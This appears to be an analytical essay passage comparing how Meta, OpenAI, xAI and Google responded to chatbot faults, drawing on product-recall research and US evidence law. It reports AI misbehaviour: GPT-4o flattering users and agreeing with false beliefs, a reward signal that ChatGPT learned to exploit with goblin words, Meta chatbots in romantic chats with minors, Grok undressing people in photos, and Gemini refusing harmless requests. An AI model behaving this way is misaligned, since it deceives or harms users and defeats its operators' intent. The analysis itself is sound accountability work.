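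At the end of August, Meta made broader changes for teenagers. Besides the new training, it limited which characters they could use, and it called both steps temporary. The Decoder (2025) reports that another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. Her admission is hard to reconcile with Stone's claim that the passages had contradicted Meta's policies all along, since Meta would only have needed to enforce those policies if they were sound. By September, contractors had new guidelines that forbid romantic role play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one (TechBriefly, 2025).

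In October, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. Staff had asked for a similar control about 19 months earlier. On 23 January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. The announcement came three days before the New Mexico filing became public and shortly before the trial. Teenagers could still use the general assistant.

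Meta continued to add protections that year. In July it began alerting supervising parents in four countries when a teenager's chat suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm (Meta, 2026). In October it extended supervision to its separate Meta AI app, where parents can see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026).

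This record fits a changed policy better than a corrected error. To correct an error, Meta only needed to delete the passages and retrain its chatbots to follow the policy it said it already had. Instead it called the old guidelines inadequate, adopted a control its managers had earlier refused, and then withdrew the characters from teenagers. An honest company might also go this far after discovering a bad mistake, and the senators and the approaching trial gave Meta reason to act whether the passages were policy or a mistake. The later conduct is therefore weaker evidence than the messages from 2024, though it supports the same conclusion.

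The courts have not decided the matter. Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in spring 2026, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026), but the cases were mainly about its social networks. That August, Meta agreed to pay a group of states up to $17 billion. The terms listed in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) cover matters like time limits and notifications on Facebook and Instagram, but not what chatbots may say to children.

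### Records made before the publicity

Meta's staff wrote the standards for colleagues and contractors to follow, when they were not answering to the press. The scandal shaped Meta's public statements in August 2025, as it would any company's. An operator's earlier internal documents are therefore usually better evidence of what it intended than its reaction to publicity.

Outsiders rarely see companies' internal documents about their chatbots. Willison (2025) found Meta's decision to keep the standards confidential understandable but frustrating, because such documents are among the best guides to how a chatbot can be expected to behave. The public learned of these rules only because Reuters obtained a copy, and of the 2024 messages only because a state sued. Without the rules and messages, Meta's prompt removal of the passages would have looked much like the correction of a mistake.

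## OpenAI's slow correction of a harmless habit, 2025 to 2026

From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly compared things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures. It told one user that ovens are "filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). OpenAI took months to deal with the habit, whereas Meta took at most two weeks to delete a rule that several of its departments had approved. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have asked for the habit, so slow removal does not prove that an operator wanted a behaviour.

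### A small change in vocabulary

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to examine the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for those too. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

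OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. A rise of 175 per cent makes a word 2.75 times as common, but the word may still be rare. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before, about one in 3,600 would do so afterwards. The starting figure is hypothetical because OpenAI published no absolute rates, which Bogdanovici criticises in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*.

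A count also cannot show whether a word is out of place. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that keeps recurring with little connection to what the conversation needs. OpenAI later made a similar distinction when it checked for other creatures. It classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

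The habit grew after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* quotes complaints that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and this time found a pattern.

### How OpenAI traced the cause

OpenAI first looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". In its system prompt, OpenAI told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, which made them about 78 times as common in a Nerdy response as in any other. OpenAI reasoned that if the model had picked up an internet fashion, the word would have been spread more evenly.

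The prompt explained some of this, but mentions of goblins were also increasing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected its training. It used Codex, its AI programming tool, to compare the model's answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to answers containing either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

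If the words had made no difference to the scores, that figure should have been about 50 per cent. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it checked, but the smallest number that could give 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. With 21 datasets, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in 75. If OpenAI checked many reward signals, one could stand out by luck, but that is an unlikely explanation here because this one belonged to the personality where most of the goblins had already turned up.

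The percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were. A small advantage may have been enough, because its effect compounds over repeated rounds of training. If each round made goblins 10 per cent more common, they would be about 2.6 times as common after ten rounds.

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, so it still had to explain why goblins appeared in other conversations. It tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without that prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, the rate might triple from 2 in 100 to 6 in 100 with the prompt, and from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000 without it. The model had apparently learned to use the words more often whether or not its instructions called for a nerdy manner.

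OpenAI probably spread the habit further by training new models on earlier models' answers. A playful answer that contained the word "goblin" and scored well could become an example response in post-training. The next model would then learn the word by imitation and use it more often, and its answers would in turn be used to train its successor. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the training data for GPT-5.5.

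Bogdanovici objects that OpenAI never separated the effects of the prompt, the reward and the reused answers, which is a fair criticism of the explanation. OpenAI could have tested it by training otherwise identical models with the reward but without the reused answers, and the other way round. The result would matter less for judging what the company intended, because nobody chose goblins under any of these explanations.

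### The remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality on 17 March 2026 and moved its users to the default one. In its release notes, OpenAI said this was "to simplify options and improve response quality", and did not mention goblins. That may have been true, but outsiders could not have learned from it that the company was correcting a fault. If nothing else had changed, the retirement would have removed about two-thirds of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, and OpenAI did record a drop.

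The company also removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing words for them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had started training before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked it to draw a unicorn in keyboard characters, the result looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

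Employees noticed the problem as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so they added a line to its prompt. Willison (2026) reproduces the line, which tells the model to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Gizmodo reports that the line appeared twice.

The line in Codex's instructions did not stop every mention of goblins. Some users of OpenClaw, a separate tool that lets AI agents operate a computer, found that GPT-5.5 kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026). OpenClaw may not have passed on Codex's instructions. Even if it did, a prompt does not remove a habit the model learned in training.

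Wired reported on the line on 28 April, the week after GPT-5.5 came out. Altman joked the same day that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". The next day, OpenAI published its post-mortem, which included a command for anyone who wanted the goblins back. The command copies Codex's instructions into a temporary file, without the lines that contain the word "goblins", and starts Codex with that copy.

### Why it took so long

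OpenAI took about four months to go from its first count to retiring the Nerdy personality, and longer to clean up its training, partly because the habit did little harm. Calling an oven a goblin doesn't mislead anyone, and some people enjoyed it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) favoured leaving the habit alone. OpenAI published a command that let programmers keep their goblins, which showed that it didn't mind if they did. It is hard to imagine the company offering a similar command to restore HH, the flattering model it withdrew in April 2025.

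The cause was also hard to find. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that show up as a sudden fall in a test score and point to a particular change. No test failed in this case. In November, staff knew that two words had become somewhat more common, but had nothing to connect them with one personality. GPT-5.4 made the pattern clearer, and the company retired Nerdy within 12 days of that model's release.

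OpenAI also had no obvious earlier version to restore. HH's flattery had arrived in one update, so the company could return to the version before it, but the mentions of goblins built up over several models. OpenAI thinks the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year. By mid-March the company had already retired GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT. If it had brought back an older model, users would have lost the improvements made since then, and the habit might have remained.

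These difficulties don't explain the whole delay. Adding a line to the prompt takes only hours, and OpenAI could have tried that in November, as it later did in Codex. It could also evidently act quickly against an annoying phrase when it minded enough. According to its release notes, an update on 16 March reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant, a model released 13 days earlier.

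So OpenAI tolerated the goblins from November, and it seems to have minded them less than the trouble of removing them. That doesn't mean it wanted them, and there is better evidence that it did not. Its staff added the line forbidding goblins to the Codex prompt before the press took any interest. Nik Pash, who works on Codex, confirmed that the model's habit of mentioning goblins was one reason for the line, according to Futurism's *Creature Feature*. OpenAI had therefore forbidden the behaviour before explaining it, whereas Meta's internal rules had allowed the behaviour that the company later disowned.

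OpenAI enjoyed the attention. It highlighted the line in its own post, and Altman kept joking about it. But this doesn't show that OpenAI planned the fault, since it may have just been making the best of an embarrassment.

The case also shows that a recurring behaviour can be misleading. Mentions of goblins increased with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the last time after OpenAI had begun its repairs. But the three increases were probably not independent signs that OpenAI tolerated the habit, since it traced them to the same reward. An outsider who didn't know that GPT-5.5 was already in training when the repairs began could easily have thought they were half-hearted.

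### A side effect of a deliberate reward

It is less clear whether the goblins were an accident. OpenAI wanted a playful model, so it wrote a prompt asking for one and built a reward to encourage playfulness. Creature metaphors scored well on that reward, and the training made them more common, as it was designed to do with any high-scoring output.

Suppose a museum pays its guides a bonus for making visitors laugh. A joke about a mummy does well, so all the guides start telling it, and new guides learn it from them. Soon a guide tells it to a visitor who only wanted directions. The museum didn't choose that joke and would not want every visitor to hear it, but it could hardly claim that the joking was an accident.

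OpenAI's position is similar. An occasional goblin in a Nerdy answer fit the design, because it was the kind of whimsy the prompt called for. The staff would probably have approved one such answer if they had seen it in advance. The constant repetition defeated the design's own aim, because a joke that turns up everywhere soon stops being playful. The spread to other users went against the design, because the point of offering a choice of personalities is that people who don't choose Nerdy don't get it.

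Two things had gone wrong. The reward was a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted, because it gave extra credit for particular words. The model then learned to use those words even without the Nerdy prompt, which the reward did not require. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a famous example of the second kind of error. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Its behaviour does not show that the researchers wanted a program that runs right.

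Mother Jones likens the goblins to Grok's remarks about "white genocide", which also turned up in unrelated conversations. But Grok had a written instruction to give a particular political message. OpenAI had rewarded a general manner that the model could have adopted in many other ways, so the reward is much weaker evidence than an instruction that anyone wanted the goblins.

OpenAI could still have foreseen that some trained habit would spread. It had learned in April 2025 that a reward based on users' ratings could help change a model's whole manner. In separate research, it found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios also improved models' behaviour in areas the training had not covered. An operator that relies on good traits spreading should not be very surprised when a silly one spreads too. But expecting some side effect is different from knowingly accepting this one,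 and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI foresaw goblins before November, so the habit was unintended until then.

The same excuse would be weaker if a new personality led to a similar habit, because OpenAI has now published an account of how such habits spread. OpenAI also says its investigation produced new tools for auditing its models' behaviour, which should make similar habits easier to catch.

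Other side effects of rewarding a personality may do more harm. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who trained five language models, including GPT-4o, to be warmer. On tasks where mistakes matter, the warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They also agreed with users' false beliefs more often, particularly when the user sounded sad, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. OpenAI could find its models' mentions of goblins by searching for the word, but an operator that relied on standard tests would probably miss a fault like this.

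## What the speed and content of the responses depended on

The five responses in the table below differ in speed, in what the operator changed and in how much of the behaviour survived. Speed is a poor guide to what the operators seem to have wanted, since Meta dropped an approved rule much faster than OpenAI dealt with its goblin problem.

| | GPT-4o's flattery | Grok's antisemitic posts | Grok's undressing of people in photographs | Meta's rule on romance with children | ChatGPT's goblins |
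|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known internal sign | Testers' doubts before the launch of 24 April 2025 | Morning of 8 July 2025 | Warnings during 2025, according to staff; 1 January 2026 at the latest | Staff objections in January 2024 | Word count in November 2025 |
| First public complaint | By 25 April 2025 | 8 July 2025 | June 2025 | April 2025 | November 2025, about the model's manner |
| First change to the product | 27 April: new system prompt | 8 July: one prompt line removed | 8 January 2026: subscribers only, on the public account | After the April article: chatbots' behaviour adjusted | 17 March 2026: Nerdy personality retired |
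| Full removal | 29 April | 8 July: bot switched off | None by November 2026 | August 2025, for the written rule | No known date |
| What the operator changed | Whole model | Prompt and old code | Access, then a filter | Rule, then training, then teenagers' access | Personality, reward signal, training data |
| What stayed or returned | Milder flattery | Permission to be politically incorrect | Edits in the app and on the website | Romantic role play with adults | Goblins in GPT-5.5 |
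| What the operator blamed | A combination of training changes | Old code | Users | An erroneous passage | A reward signal |

In all five cases, part of the problem remained after the first fix. That is poor evidence that the operator tolerated what remained, unless the operator knew about it and could have removed it. xAI could have switched off image editing in its app at any time, but OpenAI could not have kept goblins out of GPT-5.5 as easily, because the model was already in training when the company found the cause.

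### When the clock starts

In its post-mortem on the flattering update, OpenAI writes that it took "immediate action". That is accurate if the response time is measured from Sunday 27 April, when the company concluded that the model was misbehaving, but measuring from other starting points gives very different results.

| Starting point | Days to the new prompt | Days to the end of the rollback |
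|---|---|---|
| Emails to Altman in March about strange conversations | At least 27 | At least 29 |
| User's complaint of 18 April about the "biggest suckup" | 9 | 11 |
| Testers' doubts about HH, before 24 April | At least 3 | At least 5 |
| End of the release, 25 April | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI's own conclusion, 27 April | 0 | 2 |

The emails and the complaint of 18 April concerned earlier versions of GPT-4o, so they are mainly evidence about the milder flattery, which the rollback did not fix. The testers' doubts matter more for HH, because OpenAI could have acted on them by withholding the update. It considered doing so but decided to launch, and withdrew the model only later.

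People who study car recalls have the same difficulty. In *The Recall Decision Exposed*, Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) used the chronologies that American law requires carmakers to file with the safety regulator when they recall a vehicle. They measured how long 27 manufacturers took to issue a recall after first becoming aware of the defect, across 2,120 recalls between 2009 and 2018. Toyota took 429 days on average, one of the longer times. An earlier study by Eilert and colleagues (2017) started the clock when the regulator opened a formal investigation, and found that Toyota had the shortest average, at 214 days.

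The change in how response time was measured probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Eilert and colleagues studied different years and only recalls that followed an investigation. Still, the same company looked prompt by one measure and slow by the other. Even the longer figure depends on the manufacturer's own account of when it became aware of the problem.

Chatbot operators have more freedom than carmakers because they choose which dates to include in a post-mortem. For example, xAI said its staff noticed Grok's posts on the "morning" of 8 July but didn't give the hour.

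### Other explanations of speed

An operator can act fastest when it only has to undo something. xAI removed a line from Grok's prompt on the day of the scandal, and OpenAI had an earlier GPT-4o ready to restore, but no version of ChatGPT would obviously have fixed the goblin problem. Changes that are easy to undo are also easy to reinstate. xAI seems to have restored the permission in that line within about a week, so removing it had required little of the company and had not committed it to a lasting change.

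Operators also react faster to harm that many people can see. Anyone using ChatGPT on the last weekend of April 2025 could see the flattery, and Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Meta's chatbots had romantic chats with teenagers in private, and ChatGPT's conversations with people who were losing touch with reality were also private. Those private conversations did far more damage than praise for a bad business plan, but operators responded to them more slowly.

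Severity has a less obvious effect than visibility. xAI took a week to place its first limit on a feature that undressed people in photographs, which is much worse than flattery. Astvansh and colleagues report that Eilert and colleagues found carmakers took longer to issue recalls for more severe defects. Perhaps companies investigate a severe defect more carefully before they admit to it. That would be a reasonable excuse for a carmaker, but less so for a chatbot operator, which can switch a feature off while it investigates.

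The speed of a response also depends on how easily the operator can find the cause. When a brake disc failed during driving at a BMW plant on 2 June 2009, BMW used production information on the disc to identify the affected cars, and it decided on a recall 16 days after the failure. OpenAI had no similar information to trace the cause when ChatGPT began mentioning goblins. *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry* (Ni and Huang, 2018) studied recalls by the six largest carmakers in the American market from 2000 to 2012. It found that the time from first report to recall was longer for design flaws than for manufacturing flaws, and longer when more models of car were involved. Both conditions applied to the goblins, which appeared in several models and came from a reward that OpenAI had designed.

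But a company can choose not to look hard for faults. *Before It's Too Late*, a study of how firms decide when to recall a product, notes that they may investigate possible defects passively or severely delay their decisions. An operator that does not know the cause of a fault may therefore still have tolerated it. OpenAI counted its chatbot's mentions of goblins in November 2025, did not find the result alarming, and returned to the matter only months later. This approach was forgivable for mentions of goblins but would not have been for signs of distress among users.

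Removal may also lose an operator users or revenue, as OpenAI's two attempts to retire GPT-4o illustrate. In August 2025 the company reversed the removal within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to a newer model. By early 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o, and OpenAI retired it. The company may have disliked GPT-4o's manner equally both times, but far fewer customers would miss the model the second time.

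Legal threats explain some responses much better than others. In July 2025 Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan, and Grok's remarks about Polish politicians led to a complaint to the European Commission, as Maginative reports. But xAI switched the bot off within hours of the worst posts, which left officials little time to influence the decision. Meta's case is similar. State attorneys general wrote to the company in May 2025 about its chatbots, but the rule on romance stayed in place until August, when a reporter's questions led Meta to delete it within two weeks. The reporter had a copy of the rule, which the attorneys general had probably never seen.

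The content of X's response to Grok's image edits is better evidence of legal pressure than its timing. Authorities in India, France, Britain and Brussels had all reacted by 5 January 2026, three days before the first restriction. X then promised to block the edits in the app and on the website only where they were illegal. If X had mainly wanted to protect the people in the photographs, it would have had little reason to vary the block by country.

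Several of these explanations usually apply at once. OpenAI's flattering update was easy to reverse, everyone could see the fault, and few people would miss the model after one weekend, so almost any company would have withdrawn it quickly. The only explanation that fits xAI's delay over the image edits well is that the company stood to lose attention and new users.

### What research on toy recalls adds

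Chatbot scandals are too few and too varied to test these explanations properly, but toy and car manufacturers have recalled thousands of products, which gives researchers enough cases to study. In *Safety hazard and time to recall*, Hora, Bapuji and Roth (2011) asked why some toy companies take so much longer than others to recall products. According to strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*, they analysed 528 recalls by 216 firms in the United States between 1993 and 2008. They measured the time from each toy's first sale to the announcement of its recall.

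The researchers separated design faults from manufacturing faults. A toy with small magnets that a child can pull out and swallow has a design fault, because every copy is dangerous even if the factory makes it perfectly. Lead paint is a manufacturing fault. Design faults caused 76 per cent of the recalls and took about 130 days longer on average to lead to a recall than manufacturing faults did. The researchers suggest that manufacturing faults are often easier to trace, since raw materials generally come from one source. They also point out that a toy company with a design fault has to blame itself and may have to reveal details of the design to competitors.

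A second comparison is more relevant to rollbacks. In 62 per cent of the recalls, the company acted before anyone had reported injury or damage. These preventive recalls came about 750 days after the toy's first sale, compared with roughly 600 days for recalls that followed reported harm. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the urgency that public reports of injuries create. They also suggest that firms delay preventive recalls to protect their market value, because investors tend to treat them as an admission of guilt.

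Astvansh and colleagues reverse the toy study's finding, reporting longer delays for manufacturing faults. This looks like a slip, because the same sentence wrongly describes preventive recalls as the ones with reports of injury or death. Later work also suggests that recalls for design faults take longer. *Hazard severity and time to recall* (Muralidharan, Hora and Bapuji, 2022), co-written by two of the original researchers, examined 833 toy recalls by 445 firms from 1988 to 2018. When the hazard was severe, recalls took longer for design faults, for expensive toys and at firms that had recalled products before. Ni and Huang also found that design faults slowed car recalls, but in their study experience made companies faster.

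The distinction applies fairly well to chatbots. A reward signal that favours flattery resembles a design fault, because the training works as designed and still produces the wrong behaviour. Old code accidentally reintroduced into a prompt is more like a manufacturing fault. If operators resemble toy companies, they can be expected to withdraw behaviour more slowly when it follows from their own choices than when they can blame a narrower cause.

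The chatbot cases fit this loosely. xAI acted within a day in July 2025 and blamed old code, and Meta deleted its rule within two weeks and called it an error. But these explanations come from the operators, which have an incentive to describe a choice as a bug. The flattery in OpenAI's update came from training, yet OpenAI removed it within days because it could restore an older model without repairing the new one. A toy company has no similarly quick way to replace magnets that are already in children's homes.

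The difference between preventive and reactive recalls may apply better to chatbots. It is consistent with publicity making companies act faster, whatever they thought of the product before. If so, withdrawing a behaviour after a weekend of ridicule mostly shows that an operator responds to ridicule, and a quiet withdrawal before any complaint would be better evidence of what the operator wanted.

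However, the toy researchers counted from the first sale, because their data did not show when each firm learned of the fault. Their 750 days therefore include time when nobody knew of the fault as well as time when the firm knew and waited. Design faults might take longer simply because they take longer to show up, and reported injuries might bring a fault to a company's attention sooner. Ni and Huang avoided much of this problem by counting from the first report, but a slow company in their data might still have been either reluctant to act or unsure what was wrong. None of these studies measured what anyone at the companies intended.

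The number of days in toy recalls does not apply to chatbots, because a toy company has to reach shops and families, while an operator changes a chatbot on its own servers. Hora and colleagues also found that retailers, which are closer to customers, announced recalls much sooner than toy companies did. A chatbot operator is in effect both the maker and the shop. xAI is also affiliated with the social network where people complained about Grok, so it can hardly blame a delay on its distance from the people affected.

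### Deliberate features that companies withdrew

Some companies have quickly withdrawn things they had plainly built on purpose. In February 2024 Google launched a feature that let its Gemini chatbot make pictures of people, and about three weeks later it suspended the feature. A senior vice president at Google explains in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, may not want them all to have the same ethnicity.

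Raghavan wrote that the tuning also affected requests where a range made no sense, such as those about particular historical settings, and so produced inaccurate pictures. He said the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. He wrote that "this wasn't what we intended", but still defended the aim of showing a range of people. His denial is plausible, because inaccurate pictures did nothing for that aim. Google had apparently failed to check how its tuning would affect requests for a specific kind of person, which is careless but quite different from accepting the result.

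Google switched off Gemini's pictures of people quickly but took months to repair the feature. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the announcement that they would return to 28 August, just over six months after the pause. Google said in *New in Gemini* that it would offer them first in English to paying subscribers, and that it had improved its tests and tried to provoke failures before the relaunch. It still excluded pictures of children and realistic pictures of identifiable people.

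The six-month length of the pause is better evidence of what Google intended than how quickly the pause began. To stop some bad pictures, Google stopped generating all pictures of people, including many that nobody had complained about. In January 2026, X instead kept a harmful feature running and restricted it in stages. Google had a selfish reason for caution, since a second failure would have been even more embarrassing. But it also put its aim on hold until it had a fix, whereas xAI restored Grok's permission to be politically incorrect within days.

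Some withdrawals in the summer of 2026 were even faster. On Tuesday 7 July, Meta launched an image generator called Muse Image, which let people make pictures from other users' public Instagram accounts. This was on by default, so anyone who objected had to opt out. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, urged its members to do so, and Meta dropped the feature that Friday, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. Meta said it had intended to give people control over whether others could use their public content, but that is an odd way to describe a feature it had turned on for them. SAN's *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature* adds that the company removed only the ability to tag accounts and kept the image generator.

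On 30 July, Google let Google Earth users create artificial satellite images of any place from a typed description. It withdrew the tool the next day. Brumfiel (2026), in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, reports that NPR easily produced pictures of a burning Iranian oil island and a flooded US Capitol. Henk van Ess, a researcher who checks images professionally, requested images including a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza and told NPR that "nothing was refused". Google had said that it prevented images on harmful topics. After the withdrawal, it said that people had shared images that appeared to break its rules and that it was working on stronger safeguards.

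Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, treats such withdrawals as a pattern. Stan says Meta's tool lasted a week, but by Reuters' dates it lasted three days. Both companies had announced their features and explained how to use them, so the features were deliberate. Google may not have wanted fake pictures of disasters, but it had built a tool that made them on request. Yet it withdrew that tool in a day, faster than OpenAI withdrew its flattering model. A new feature is easy to drop because hardly anyone depends on it yet, whether the company had misjudged the risk or had decided to take it and see who complained.

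### Cases nobody hears about

Every case so far became public, which biases the comparison. If an operator knows about a fault but leaves it in place, and no journalist or user publicly objects, there is no response to time. Meta's rule on romance was nearly such a case.

Suppose an operator knowingly tolerates 40 faults, four of them become public, and it withdraws three of those four within a week. The operator has removed 7.5 per cent of the faults it knew about, and only under pressure, but an outsider who knows of only four would see a company that promptly removes three-quarters of its faults.

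Operators presumably fix many faults before users notice them, and those cases seldom make the news either. For example, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini in June 2025 after its own monitoring detected a problem, and the withdrawal is known mainly from a short release note. A collection of scandals therefore leaves out both the worst cases of operators tolerating faults and the best cases of operators fixing them, and it can't show which is more common.

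Research on recalls has a similar gap. Hora and colleagues' 216 cases include only toys that companies recalled, so a dangerous toy that a firm sold for years without recalling would not be among them. Eilert and colleagues began with 381 investigations by the car safety regulator, which led to 201 recalls. The other investigations may have concerned harmless complaints, or defects that manufacturers persuaded the regulator not to pursue. In either case there is no recall date, so the average time to recall excludes them.

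A dated list of the faults an operator knew about, including those it chose not to fix, would solve most of this problem, but operators rarely publish one.

### Which features of a response are most useful

A feature of an operator's response is useful evidence if an operator that had tolerated the behaviour would probably have responded differently from one that had not. The likelihood ratio measures this difference, but nobody has the data to calculate it for chatbots. The ranking here, from most to least useful, is therefore a judgement from a few cases.

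1. The behaviour, or the instruction behind it, comes back. By then the operator knows what it does, so it can no longer plead ignorance. A returning instruction is better evidence than a returning habit, because somebody has to put the instruction there. xAI's restored permission is therefore much stronger evidence than the goblins in GPT-5.5.

2. The operator accepts a real cost to remove the behaviour. An operator that had been content with it would rarely pay much once the headlines had faded. Google's six months without pictures of people count for more than any apology. The cost must be due to the removal, though, and this is uncertain for the accuracy that OpenAI gave up in October 2026, since shorter answers also save money.

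3. The operator restores a version that still has the fault. This shows what it was willing to live with, as when OpenAI went back to a model that its chief executive had just criticised. But in an emergency there may be only one version ready, so the choice becomes more telling if the operator keeps that version for months when it could have made a better one.

4. The explanation fits what the operator said and wrote before. Meta called its rule an error, then admitted that its guidelines had been inadequate, and the two statements sit badly together. An operator that is honestly looking for a cause may also change its story, however, as OpenAI did in the week after the flattering update. A consistent story is weak evidence too, because a careful press office can produce one for any version of events. (Internal documents from before the scandal would rank above everything here, but they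 are not part of the response.)

5. The operator acts quickly. Ridicule, an easy remedy or a lawyer's advice can all produce a fast response from a company that had knowingly accepted the behaviour. Slowness is somewhat more useful, provided the operator knew about the harm and had a quick remedy at hand. That was true of xAI in the first week of January 2026, but not of OpenAI while it was still looking for the source of its goblins.

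## How courts treat a repair as evidence

If a shop lays non-slip mats after a customer falls, the customer's lawyers generally cannot use the mats as evidence in an American court that the shop was careless. Judges have followed this principle since the nineteenth century. It now affects how people suing OpenAI can use the company's April 2025 withdrawal of a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

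### The federal rule

Federal courts apply Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*. The rule covers measures that would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely. A plaintiff cannot use them to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it in its notes, which Crushendo's study guide *FRE 407* quotes. The first is that a repair "is not in fact an admission", since people also make repairs after pure accidents or after injuries that the victim partly caused. The second, which the committee found more persuasive, is that people might put off making things safer if every repair became evidence against them.

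Rollbacks, like other repairs, are weak evidence of fault, since a careful company and a careless one would both probably make them. But courts also exclude this evidence to encourage companies to make repairs, and that reason would justify the rule even if repairs were excellent evidence of fault. Excluding a repair is therefore not a finding that it proves nothing.

A judge may admit evidence of a repair for other purposes. A plaintiff can use it to contradict a witness. The plaintiff can also use it to prove who controlled the thing that caused the harm, or that a precaution was feasible, if the parties disagree on those points. In Crushendo's example, a shop manager testifies that non-slip mats were not feasible, and the customer can then point out that the shop later installed some. Similarly, if an OpenAI witness testified that the company could not have removed the update quickly,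 a plaintiff could reply that the rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI could keep this evidence out by conceding that a quick removal was feasible.

The rule's wording does not stop a company from citing its own repair as a sign of good faith, though a judge might exclude it as irrelevant. A company that does so would invite questions about what the repair left in place. The rule also does not cover what staff wrote before the harm, such as the Meta messages from 2024 or any surviving messages about sycophancy from OpenAI's Slack channel.

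### Harm before and after the rollback

Rule 407 applies only to measures taken after the harm, as the committee made explicit in a 1997 note that appears in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). The rule does not cover a change that a company makes before the harm, even if the product was already on sale.

This matters to OpenAI because most of the deaths in the lawsuits came after the rollback. Stein-Erik Soelberg, for example, killed his mother and himself in August 2025. In a case like his, lawyers can use the rollback to show that OpenAI knew by April that GPT-4o could flatter people too much, because the rollback came before the deaths. They could not use OpenAI's October 2025 update for people in distress in the same way, because it came afterwards.

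Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, before OpenAI released HH, the version it later withdrew. The rollback came after his death, but it probably restored the version he had been using. It is hard to see how that would have made his death less likely, so the rollback may not count as a remedial measure in his case.

Rule 407 fits best if someone was harmed during the few days when HH was in use. OpenAI acted after a weekend of ridicule and may not have known of any injury. Courts disagree about whether that matters, which is the subject of Boyko and Vacca's article *Who Knew?*. The textbook section *§ 13.02 Rationale* cites a 2010 Arizona ruling that a defendant does not need to know of the injury, because it may still fear claims from people it has not heard of. Under that reasoning, the rule would protect OpenAI.

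### California's exception

Many of the suits over GPT-4o are in California's state courts, which apply the state's own Evidence Code. Section 1151 makes later precautions inadmissible to prove "negligence or culpable conduct" (FindLaw, *California Code, Evidence Code*, 2025), but it does not mention defective products. The omission matters because California also has strict product liability, under which a company is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care.

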